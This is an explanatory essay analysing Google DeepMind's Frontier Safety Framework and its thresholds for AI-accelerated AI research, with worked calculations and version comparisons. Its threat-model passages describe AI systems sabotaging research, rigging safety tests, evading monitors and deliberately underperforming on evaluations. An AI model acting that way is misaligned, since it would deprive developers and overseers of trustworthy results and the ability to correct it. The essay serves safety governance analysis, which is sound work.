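# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the acceleration of AI research

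## What the framework is and why it has thresholds for AI research

The Frontier Safety Framework is a published set of rules that Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models, uses to look for dangerous abilities in its most advanced AI models and decide how to respond. It applies to "frontier" models, whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models, and only to risks of significant or severe harm. Google's wider AI Principles and safety practices cover other problems. The current edition, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers four risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. AI research here means building better AI, which the company calls machine learning research and development.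 Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes the method Google DeepMind launched in May 2024. Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm in a given area, then set a threshold, called a critical capability level (CCL), at the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in that harm. The company tests its models often enough to have warning before one crosses a threshold. When a model comes close, the company applies a plan, mainly to protect the model from theft and prevent its misuse. The framework was launched as preparation, since Dragan and colleagues thought the models of the time could not yet pose these risks.

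Google DeepMind published version 1.0 a few days before the AI Seoul Summit, where Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish frameworks of this kind. In August 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson still named the Seoul commitments among the company's public commitments, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt such a framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later listed twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

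Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended grades of security against theft for models that reach the thresholds |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; misalignment protocols for the AI research thresholds; safety reviews of large-scale use inside Google |
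| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | A lower tier of thresholds; a single area for AI research and misalignment; a glossary |

Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). AI research has had its own thresholds in all four editions.

Google DeepMind writes the framework and judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, involving outside experts and testers when it sees fit. It acknowledges in version 3.1 that its assessments will often be partly subjective. This discretion drew criticism early. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that version 1.0 contained no commitments and expressed hope that the company had merely been rushing to publish something before the AI Seoul Summit.

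### How faster AI research could lead to harm

Most of the thresholds concern abilities that worry Google DeepMind because of what an attacker would do with them. AI research differs because the company wants its models to be good at it and is itself one of the heaviest users of models for this purpose. In version 3.1, the company writes that it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. The harm from a model that speeds up AI research would also be indirect. It would come from what the faster research produces, who gets hold of it, and how little time everyone else has to react.

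In 2024 Dragan and colleagues gave two reasons for including AI research in the framework. A model skilled at it might help spread other models with dangerous abilities, or it might set off a "rapid and unmanageable escalation" of AI capabilities. By version 3.1, Google DeepMind was giving a broader reason, that such skill could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. The company names three ways this could lead to severe harm: misuse, misalignment and structural risk.

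Misuse is the most familiar of these, and much of it depends on access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, train away its refusals, and escape the monitoring that Google applies to its own services. Security specialists call this theft exfiltration. If a hostile state stole the weights of a model that can do the work of an AI research team, it could use the model to build a stronger one, for example one that is better at designing pathogens and has no safeguards. Google DeepMind makes roughly this argument for the higher of its two AI research thresholds, warning that a thief with enough computing power could quickly get far beyond the other dangerous abilities on its list. The need for computing power limits who could do this, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*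 (2025) notes that most of the company's scenarios for AI research involve well-resourced actors.

A misaligned model could do harm without being stolen. As a laboratory hands more of its research to AI, it depends more on systems whose aims it cannot fully check, and the same report describes a capable but untrusted assistant that subtly subverts development. For example, an AI assistant might write the test for whether the next model deceives its users, and leave out the cases that model would fail. The researchers would see a clean result and use the new model to develop its successor. Google DeepMind sorts the ways a model could do severe harm from inside a company into sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. Where a model is used therefore matters a great deal. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) pointed to the likely use of such models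 in AI development, and extended the company's safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use.

Structural risk could arise even if every model behaved well and nobody stole anything. Version 3.1 doesn't define the term, but the Gemini 3 Pro report describes it as AI progress so fast that human oversight and governance cannot respond in time. For example, if a legislature needs two years to pass a law on some kind of model, and AI progress runs at four times its old speed, the models in use when the law takes effect will be ahead of the ones its drafters studied by what used to be eight years of progress. Some institutions cannot speed up in response. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even an AI able to improve itself could not hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates. Google DeepMind also worries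 that a large gap between those who have automated AI research and those who have not could destabilise relations between states or concentrate economic power.

The case for the AI research thresholds rests on reasoning about a situation that has not yet occurred. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked specialists what resources each step had required, so that it could estimate how much AI might reduce those requirements. It has no such record for AI research. The company describes the AI research scenarios as abstract, uncertain and novel, and does not try to model them quantitatively. It set the thresholds where its research as a whole suggested a meaningful need for stronger safeguards. This is reasonable when the alternative is to wait for an accident, but it means that the thresholds reflect a judgement about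 when to take more care, and nobody has calculated how dangerous a model becomes when it crosses one.

### The main terms, in the order a model meets them

Google DeepMind first runs early warning evaluations on a new Gemini model. These test for particular dangerous abilities and are meant to show how close the model is to a threshold before it gets there. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It assesses a later version again if the gain in capability is large enough that it could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

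A critical capability level is the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind compares its assessment results with an alert threshold set slightly below each of these levels. It leaves this gap because models keep improving between assessments, so the successor to a model that looks safe today may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The framework has two critical capability levels for AI research. Roughly, AI reaches the acceleration level when it substantially speeds up AI progress, and the automation level when it can fully do the work of AI researchers.

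Crossing an alert threshold triggers a closer look and a response plan. In most cases the plan centres on safeguards, either for the weights (such as tighter control over who can access them) or for the model in use (such as monitoring, further safety training, or limits on what it may do). But if the closer look suggests that the model is still far from the critical capability level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be only to move the alert threshold, with no new restrictions.

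A model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A body inside Google reviews the safety case before the company releases the model. If the model reaches a critical capability level for AI research, that body must also review the safety case before high-risk internal deployment, which means using the model inside Google for work, such as automating AI research, that could enable severe harm.

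Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for risks that are significant but not severe. The relevant TCL here concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then reassesses the risk periodically but does not require a safety case.

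The Gemini 3 Pro assessment of November 2025, made under version 3.0, illustrates how these steps work together in cybersecurity. The model solved 11 of 12 challenges in one hard set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had met the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical capability level, and kept its safeguards in place. With an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the company could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and decided only after further analysis that it had not. When the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a level, its stated practice is to label the model as possibly at that level and apply safeguards accordingly.

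### How much AI research AI already does

What looked remote in May 2024 is now partly routine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the test. But reproducing results is a modest part of research. Anthropic cautions that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so measuring that requires information from inside the companies.

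Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the method started from about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Because Anthropic's own product did the grading, there is reason to treat the exact percentage with caution. Generous grading is less likely to explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six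 months, provided that the grading standard stayed the same throughout.

These figures measure who does the work, but the acceleration level is about how fast AI progresses. AI can do more of the work without speeding up progress much. If AI halves the time it takes to write the code for an experiment, but the experiment still occupies the same computers for three weeks and people still take a week to decide what to try next, overall progress barely speeds up. Google DeepMind's latest findings about its own research fit this pattern. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved.

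Anyone applying the framework to a Gemini model must now decide whether the model has reached the acceleration level or the automation level, and on what evidence. If it has reached or nearly reached either level, they need to know what Google DeepMind has committed to do, and whether that commitment requires the company to stop releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further.

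## What the two AI research thresholds say

Google DeepMind has rewritten and renamed both AI research thresholds twice. The table gives the wording in each version. "R&D" means research and development, and "ML" means machine learning. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 share a row because the company changed neither threshold in April 2026.

| Version | Acceleration level | Automation level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | *Machine Learning R&D level 1:* the model "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or could speed up other AI research groups to a comparable degree | *Machine Learning R&D level 2:* the model "could fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" for "a fraction of human labor costs", which might allow "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities" |
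| 2.0 | *Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1:* the model "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", so that AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | *Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1:* the model "can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost", compared with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | *ML R&D acceleration level 1:* the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | *ML R&D automation level 1:* the model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

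The glossary that Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 explains the steps of an assessment but does not define "AI progress", "substantially" or "team". Anyone applying the thresholds has to interpret those words, and the earlier versions are the best guide to what the company meant.

### From what a model could do to what it has done

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind asked assessors to judge whether a leading laboratory's research would go much faster if it used the model widely. A model could therefore reach the acceleration level based on tests alone, before anyone had used it for anything. The company also counted abilities that a model would gain from foreseeable further training, or from software that gives it tools to work with. A model that did little for Google's own experts could still qualify if it gave a comparable boost to a weaker research group.

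Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) accepts either good evidence that a model can speed up AI progress or a record that it has done so, which makes it the easiest version to satisfy on this point. Seven months later, Google DeepMind removed the word "can" in version 3.0, and a model now reaches the acceleration level only if people have already used it to speed up AI progress.

That makes the level harder to reach, and a given model would reach it later. Suppose Google finishes training a model in January, starts using it across its research teams in February, and can show by August that progress has sped up. Under versions 1.0 and 2.0, the model would have reached the level in January if tests that month had shown what it could do. Under the current wording, it reaches the level in August at the earliest, when its successor may already be in training.

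The change is defensible because predicting how much a model would speed up a laboratory is hard, and a record of faster progress is stronger evidence than a forecast. Since Google DeepMind expects nobody else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, its own experience should also be a fair guide to what the model can do for anyone. This argument is strong for a model that the company has used heavily for a year, but weak for one that is two weeks old or that the company has held back from its own researchers.

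The current wording also fits poorly with the rest of the framework. A critical capability level is supposed to mark what a model can do, but this wording depends on how the model has been used. If two companies trained equally capable models and only one used its model for research, only that model would have reached the acceleration level, even though a thief would gain just as much from stealing the other.

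A related problem arises when a new model replaces an old one. The new model has no record, so on a literal reading it starts below the acceleration level even if its weaker predecessor had reached it. It would be sensible to carry the finding over, and Google DeepMind probably would, but the definition does not require it. The definition also affects internal use, because the first model to reach the level will do so through high-risk internal deployment. The requirement of a safety case for such deployment therefore cannot apply until the model's work has already had its effect. Until then, Google DeepMind has to rely on the alert threshold and on the tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness.

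It may also be unclear which model has reached the level. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, and cites this as a reason not to recommend even stricter protection for the weights. Suppose researchers use one Gemini model to plan experiments, a smaller one to write code and a separate system to search for better algorithms, and progress doubles, though perhaps none of the three would have had much effect alone. An assessor could conclude that all three have reached the level, because people used each of them to accelerate AI development, or that none has, because no single model caused the acceleration. The first answer is more cautious and fits the wording at least as well, since the company requires only that people have used the model for this purpose and that faster progress resulted.

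Google DeepMind no longer specifies whose progress has to speed up. Version 1.0 referred to research at a leading laboratory or another research group, but since version 2.0 the company has written only of "AI progress". If that means worldwide progress, one company could double its own pace without reaching the threshold. Google DeepMind's plan to consult information about its own research suggests that it would look at progress inside Google, the only place where it can measure the effect directly.

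Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, and the change of wording affects how to read that finding. If the company measured acceleration well, the finding nearly settles whether the model reaches the threshold in version 3.1. Under version 1.0, an assessor would also have had to ask whether research would speed up if Google, or someone else, made fuller use of the model.

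Google DeepMind kept "can" for the automation level, so the two thresholds now rest on different kinds of evidence. Under a literal reading, a new model able to replace every research team would reach the automation level on the day its training ended, without having reached the acceleration level. This matters little, because the company attaches its strongest recommendations to the automation level anyway. The models to worry about are those that could double the pace of research but have not yet had the chance, and that cannot replace a whole team. They would have reached the acceleration level under versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework, but today they reach neither level.

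### How much faster is "substantially"?

Google DeepMind's example of sufficient acceleration changed from a tripling of algorithmic progress in version 1.0 to a doubling of overall AI progress in version 2.0. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers get the same result from less computing power. Overall AI progress also depends on how much computing power developers have, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean a lower bar.

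An example shows how close the two may be. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so that after a year developers need only a sixth of the computing power for the same result. At twice that pace, algorithms would make two years of improvement in one, or 6 × 6 = 36-fold. At three times the pace, they would improve 6 × 6 × 6 = 216-fold in a year. Doubling the yearly figure to twelvefold would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

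Now suppose that the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold a year. The two gains multiply, so developers' effective computing power grows 6 × 4 = 24-fold a year. Google DeepMind used a similar measure in version 1.0 under the name "effective compute", which combines computing power, algorithmic progress, and the size of the model and its training data. Because the gains multiply, the natural way to compare two rates of progress is to divide their logarithms:

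speed-up = log(new yearly growth) ÷ log(old yearly growth)

If the pace of algorithmic progress triples and computing power keeps growing as before, the new yearly growth is 216 × 4 = 864-fold. Since log 864 ÷ log 24 is about 2.1, AI progress as a whole would be slightly more than twice as fast.

| Case | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from computing power | Combined yearly gain | Overall pace |
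|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6× | 4× | 24× | 1.0 |
| Algorithmic progress twice as fast | 36× | 4× | 144× | 1.6 |
| Overall progress twice as fast (example in 2.0) | 144× | 4× | 576× | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic progress three times as fast (example in 1.0) | 216× | 4× | 864× | 2.1 |

To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 144-fold a year, about 2.8 times their old pace. The example in version 1.0 is 3 times the old pace. On these figures, Google DeepMind made the level only slightly easier to reach in February 2025.

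The result depends mostly on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms. If that share is *s*, measured in logarithms, then tripling algorithmic progress makes overall progress 1 + 2*s* times as fast. The two examples are equally demanding when algorithms account for half of all progress. Algorithms account for 56 percent in the worked example. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, their share would be 44 percent and tripling algorithmic progress would make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, so version 2.0 would be slightly more demanding. If their share were three quarters, tripling algorithmic progress would make overall progress 2.5 times as fast, and version 1.0 would be clearly more demanding.

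The calculation rests on several other assumptions. It assumes that the sixfold estimate describes 2020 to 2024, Google DeepMind's baseline period in version 2.0. It also holds growth in computing power at an illustrative fourfold while algorithmic progress speeds up, although better AI might also speed up that growth by helping to design chips or attracting more investment. Finally, it assumes that effective computing power is a fair measure of "AI progress". Measuring progress by test scores, or by the length of the tasks that models can complete, could give a different answer for the same events.

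The example in version 1.0 used algorithmic progress. Switching to overall progress made AI's contribution harder to isolate, which the company may not have intended. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress just as growth in computing power stops, perhaps because of a shortage of chips or electricity. Effective computing power would then grow 36-fold a year instead of 24-fold, and overall progress would be only about 1.1 times as fast as before. AI would be contributing as much to research as in the second row of the table, but an assessor looking at overall progress would hardly see it.

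In version 3.0 Google DeepMind dropped the numbers. It had introduced both with "e.g.", so they were never binding, but they gave readers a rough idea of how much acceleration it had in mind. Without them, an assessor could call a pace of 1.3 times the old one substantial, which would make the level easier to reach, or decide that a doubling is not enough, which would make it harder. The assessor is Google DeepMind, which wants to keep using and selling the model, and that is a reason to prefer even a rough number.

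The company also replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with undated "historical rates". If progress ran at 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate one year and 2 times the 2020–2024 rate the next, the second year would be only a third faster than the first. Someone who counted the first year as history might not find that change substantial. If acceleration is gradual, a baseline that moves with it could prevent the level from ever being reached. An assessor can avoid this by continuing to compare with 2020–2024, which the current wording allows.

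Google DeepMind gave no reason in version 3.0 for dropping the numbers, and Flynn and colleagues did not mention the change when they announced that version. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve its most rigorous measures. The misuse thresholds show this clearly. In version 2.0, one cyberattack threshold was based on cutting an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more, and version 3.0 replaced this with additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same revision removed the number from the acceleration level without adding a reference to harm, so an assessor has neither a speed nor an amount of damage to compare against.

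Google DeepMind may have thought a multiplier too hard to measure, since a laboratory would need a reliable estimate of its pace both with and without AI. That would be understandable, but the same difficulty applies to "substantially". The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, complains more broadly that the company could better justify its thresholds, and that the framework depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The lack of a number makes both problems worse, because outsiders who disagree with a finding have no definite standard to cite.

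### From the whole pipeline to "any team"

Google DeepMind originally defined the automation level as automating the entire AI research pipeline, which presumably runs from the first idea for an experiment to a finished model. Version 3.0 refers instead to the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities. Teams have budgets, members and a record of past work, so they are easier to compare with an AI system than a whole pipeline is. But "any" could mean that an AI system must be able to do the work of every such team, or that doing the work of one is enough.

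The threshold is much higher under one reading than the other. Suppose Google has twenty such teams, and an AI system can fully replace the one that filters training data but not those that decide which new methods to try. The system has reached the automation level if replacing one team is enough, but it may be years away if it has to replace every team.

The wording suggests a system that could replace every team, because "any" ordinarily means "every" after "can". The company's justification supports this reading. Version 3.0 kept almost the same argument the company had used for automating the whole pipeline, that someone who stole the system could soon gain abilities far beyond the other dangerous ones. A system that could replace only the data-filtering team would not give a thief that power. The company also recommends its highest grade of security at this level, which would be strange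 for a system that had automated one routine job.

Even on that reading, the level is somewhat easier to reach than in version 2.0, because the current wording covers only the teams' work and not the division of people and computing power among them. A system might also be able to replace any single team while the others remain human, yet fail if it replaced them all, because it had been relying on the human teams to catch its mistakes. That system would arguably meet the current definition, but it could not run the whole pipeline. Anyone who reports on the automation level should state which reading they used, and it would be prudent to look more closely if even one team is fully replaced.

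Version 2.0 also changed the cost condition. In version 1.0 the AI had to work at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and in version 2.0 at a cost competitive with that of people who use AI tools. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year without AI tools, and people with those tools could do the same work for $6 million. An AI system that did all of it for $6 million would meet the version 2.0 condition but might not meet the version 1.0 condition, since "a fraction" suggests something well below the human cost, perhaps $2 million. At $9 million the system would be cheaper than the team without tools but would meet neither condition. On balance, Google DeepMind made the level easier to reach in version 2.0, though the cost condition gets harder to meet as better tools lower the cost of work done by people who use them.

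The phrase "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", in versions 3.0 and 3.1, lowers the threshold slightly again, because an AI system that costs a little more than the team could still qualify. The company no longer mentions people who use AI tools, but it probably doesn't need to, since a real team at Google in 2026 already uses them. "All-inclusive" presumably means counting computing and other overheads along with salaries, but the company does not list which costs it includes. That matters because computing can make up much of the cost of an AI system's work, while salaries make up much of a human team's.

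Google DeepMind also removed the reference to hyperbolic growth after version 1.0. Growth is hyperbolic when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If AI capabilities doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, the total time would never exceed two years, no matter how many doublings there were. Real growth would hit a limit before then, such as the supply of chips, but the pattern explains why the company treated full automation as a separate threshold. Automated researchers could build better ones, which would need less time for the next round. The company had written only that automation would "potentially" lead to hyperbolic growth, so removing the phrase did not change what a model has to do to reach the level.

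The choice between readings makes some difference for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model must be able to replace every team, Gemini 4 Argon is below the level, because Google DeepMind still has humans involved in its AI research. If replacing one team is enough, an assessor would also need to know whether any single team's work could now continue without its people.

### From misuse to misalignment

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind classed AI research as a misuse risk, like biological weapons and cyberattacks. The danger it described at the acceleration level was that a mismanaged model could help malicious people develop advanced AI of their own, which would increase the possible harm if AI models by then had the abilities described in its other thresholds. This focus on misuse never quite fitted the company's own account of its concerns. The escalation of AI capabilities that Dragan and colleagues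 feared in the same month could happen with no malicious person involved, and version 1.0 left misaligned AI to future work.

In version 2.0, the company kept AI research under misuse and had a separate section on deceptive alignment, by which it meant AI systems deliberately undermining human control. By then it saw that the misuse category was too narrow. In its list of future work, Google DeepMind wrote that models at the AI research thresholds might need measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that safety measures and social institutions could keep adapting as AI development sped up. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly warned that the uncontrolled spread of such models would make it harder for society to manage the pace of development.

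Version 3.0 made AI research a separate risk area. Google DeepMind now warned that models with these abilities might be better at undermining human control, and that developers might deploy them more widely and at greater risk because they are useful. It still listed misuse by outsiders as a risk. Its justification for the automation level had described an actor who might race ahead with a stolen or uncontrolled model, and it now referred to an actor "(or AI systems)". Flynn and colleagues added that such models might take undirected action. Models could do this without a public release, which helps to explain why the company extended its safety reviews to internal use in the same version.

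Version 3.1 merged the risks from AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind listed the merger among its changes but didn't explain it. The GovAI researcher presumes that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. This is plausible because a model that does much of a laboratory's research is well placed to sabotage that research, and monitoring the model's work would help against sabotage whether or not the model had sped up the research.

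The merger changed the treatment of misalignment more than that of AI research. Version 3.0 had two exploratory thresholds for misalignment. The company named both critical capability levels but called them illustrative and set no conditions for accepting the risk. The lower one had almost the same definition as today's tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reached the higher one when the company could not rule out that it would undermine human control even while monitors read its outputs, including its working notes. In version 3.1, the company turned the lower threshold into the tracked level and removed the higher one.

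As a result, the only critical capability levels in the merged area concern AI research. A model that could hide its intentions from monitors but was mediocre at AI research would reach no critical level there, so it would not need a safety case. Google DeepMind could reply that the tracked level covers such a model, since the company promises further safeguards if it judges the remaining risk of internal use unacceptable. That reply depends on the definition of the tracked level, which the GovAI review calls notably vague and arguably the most important of the new levels to get right. By October 2026 the company was using a third label, "Loss of Control", under which it assessed AI research, stealth and alignment together in the Gemini 4 Argon report.

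Moving AI research out of the misuse category also changed which arguments the company lists for releasing a model. For misuse, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. It does not list this consideration for judging deployment safeguards for AI research and misalignment. The omission makes sense because a competitor's unsafe model does not make Google's model less likely to sabotage Google's research. However, the lists are only examples, and the company still allows the comparison when deciding how well to protect a model's weights.

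The reclassification may also help to explain the change from "could" to "has been used". "Could" was the right word for the danger of theft, because an assessor needs to know what a thief could do with the model. If the danger is instead that society cannot keep up with AI progress, the harm comes from the actual speed of that progress, which a record of acceleration measures directly. But Google DeepMind still counts misuse among the ways these models could lead to severe harm, and its case for stronger security at the acceleration level is still about what someone could do with stolen weights. The current wording takes effect too late for that purpose, since the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model can speed up research, whether or not Google has used it to do so.

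## How to tell whether a model is near a threshold

### When Google DeepMind tests a model

In the framework's first version, 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to run its early warning evaluations on a fixed schedule, each time a model's effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training run). Effective compute combines computing power, model size, training data and better methods on a single scale. The company does this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how much each change will improve a model. If a new method improves a model as much as doubling the computing power would, effective compute doubles, even if the developer buys no new chips.

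The company estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This roughly matches the rule of thumb that the computing power needed for training is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data. Under that rule, a developer who makes both 2.45 times as large needs six times as much computing power (2.45 × 2.45 ≈ 6). If better methods account for a factor of 1.5, computing power rises only fourfold, and the model and its data each double.

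Google DeepMind matched the sensitivity of the tests to this schedule. It would design them to give a warning before a model came within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level. If the critical level lies at 900 units of effective compute, the tests must give a warning by 150 units. A model tested at 140 units might not trigger the warning, but it would at the next test, at 840 units, while still below the critical level. If the company tested only after every tenfold rise, the next test would come at 1,400 units, after the model had passed the critical level.

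A schedule based on effective compute also adjusts automatically when progress speeds up. At the 24-fold yearly growth from the earlier worked example, a sixfold rise takes almost seven months. If the overall pace of progress doubles, it takes about three and a half months, so the tests come twice as often without anyone changing the rule. The three-month limit on fine-tuning does not adjust, so each three-month period would then contain twice as much progress. This matters more for AI research than for the other risk areas, because progress speeds up as models approach the AI research thresholds.

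However, effective compute has weaknesses as a trigger. It tracks general performance, so it might miss a model that improves at AI research faster than it improves overall. It also misses gains that come after training, such as those from better tools or more time to work on a problem.

Google DeepMind dropped the fixed schedule in later versions of the framework. Version 3.1 instead ties the full assessment to a model's first release outside the company. It makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers, if a body inside Google would accept the risk even if the model had reached a critical level. To decide whether a later version of the model needs a new full assessment, staff look at general test scores and basic facts such as the model's size and the kinds of data it handles. They may also rerun some of the automated early warning evaluations in a lighter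 form.

Google DeepMind's definition of a model affects how often it does the full assessment. The company treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version that became much better at research through fine-tuning alone would therefore count as an update, and the company would have to assess it fully only if it decided that the improvement mattered.

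The gap is larger for AI research, because the required assessment comes before external release and the company can start using a model for its own research well before that. Google could use a new model to design experiments for six months before releasing it, and the rule would require the first full assessment only at the end of that period. The company promises to manage risks "as appropriate" throughout development and may test more often if progress is fast, so it could well assess the model sooner, but no fixed trigger requires it to. Anyone checking an assessment should find out when Google began using the model for research, as well as when it released the model.

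In version 1.0 of the framework, a model reached the alert threshold by passing a set of tests. In version 3.1, the threshold may also be based on expert assessments and other information, and the company may move it if the safety buffer looks too small. This flexibility is useful when tests become outdated, but outsiders can no longer tell from test scores alone whether a model has reached the threshold.

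Google DeepMind also tries to test what people could build with the model, which matters at least as much for AI research as how it answers a single question. Assessors may add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a long task in steps, and give the model more computing power while it works. This should give a better estimate of what a research team could do with the model. These methods don't help if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Google DeepMind covered that possibility in its October 2026 assessment of Gemini 4 Argon for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The concern also applies to AI research, because a misaligned model might try to look harmless in order to get a role in developing its successors.

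### Why the company may use its own research as evidence

Under a special rule in the framework for the AI research thresholds, Google DeepMind may judge how close a model is using information about its own success at speeding up research, in addition to tests. The company reasons that, for most dangerous abilities, an outsider might work much harder to get harmful results from a model than the company works to assess it. A state weapons programme could spend years on a task that Google's assessors tried for a few weeks, so the assessors need to be careful not to read too much into a poor result. But the company expects nobody to try much harder at speeding up AI research than its own staff do. If its researchers have tried hard to speed up their work with a model and failed, others would probably fail too.

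This is a good argument for looking at the company's own record. The record comes from real projects rather than a stand-in for research, so it reflects deadlines and the parts of the job that are hard to put in a test. It also reveals problems that a test would miss, such as a model that writes code quickly but makes mistakes that take a week to find.

The argument is weaker as a guarantee that others couldn't do more with the model, because it concerns effort, and two groups can put in similar effort with very different results. One might have better software for running many AI agents at once, or be more willing to let them work unsupervised. Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that such differences may be large. METR, which had deep access to Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards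 Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the increase to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant end-to-end acceleration in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic may have had better models for this work, but it may also have used its models better, in which case Google's record would understate what someone else could do with Gemini. The two companies may also have been measuring different things.

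The rule has two practical drawbacks. First, the evidence is private. Outsiders can run a public test on a released Gemini model and compare scores, but they cannot see how long Google's experiments took last year, how many failed, or how much computing power they used. Google DeepMind decides what to measure, measures it, and decides what to publish. Its Gemini 4 Argon report has a subsection on independent external testing for each of the three misuse areas, but none for the AI research thresholds. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine such records, although Anthropic had parts of the resulting report redacted.

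The other drawback is that a record of faster research exists only after the research has become faster, which is too late for an early warning. For that, the company would have to look for signs that come before overall acceleration, such as agents finishing longer projects without help, or people approving more of the agents' proposals unchanged. The rule allows this, since it covers evidence about whether a model is near a threshold as well as at one, but it does not specify which signs the company should track.

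The word "may" also lets the company ignore its own record of use. If tests looked reassuring while researchers were reporting large gains, the framework would not expressly require the assessors to consider those gains. But ignoring them would be hard to defend for the acceleration level, which is defined by how a model has been used.

### RE-Bench and the Gemini results

The main public test in Google's assessments has been RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark). *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) sets out seven tasks like those research engineers do at an AI laboratory. In one, the model has to make a training script run faster without changing its result. In another, it has to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out the standard design. In a third, it has to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training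 run. Each task comes with a working but poor starting solution and a way to score improvements automatically.

METR's researchers converted the scores to a common scale, on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution written by an expert scores 1. They had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. About a quarter of the attempts matched or beat the reference solution, so a score of 1 is well above what an expert typically achieves in that time.

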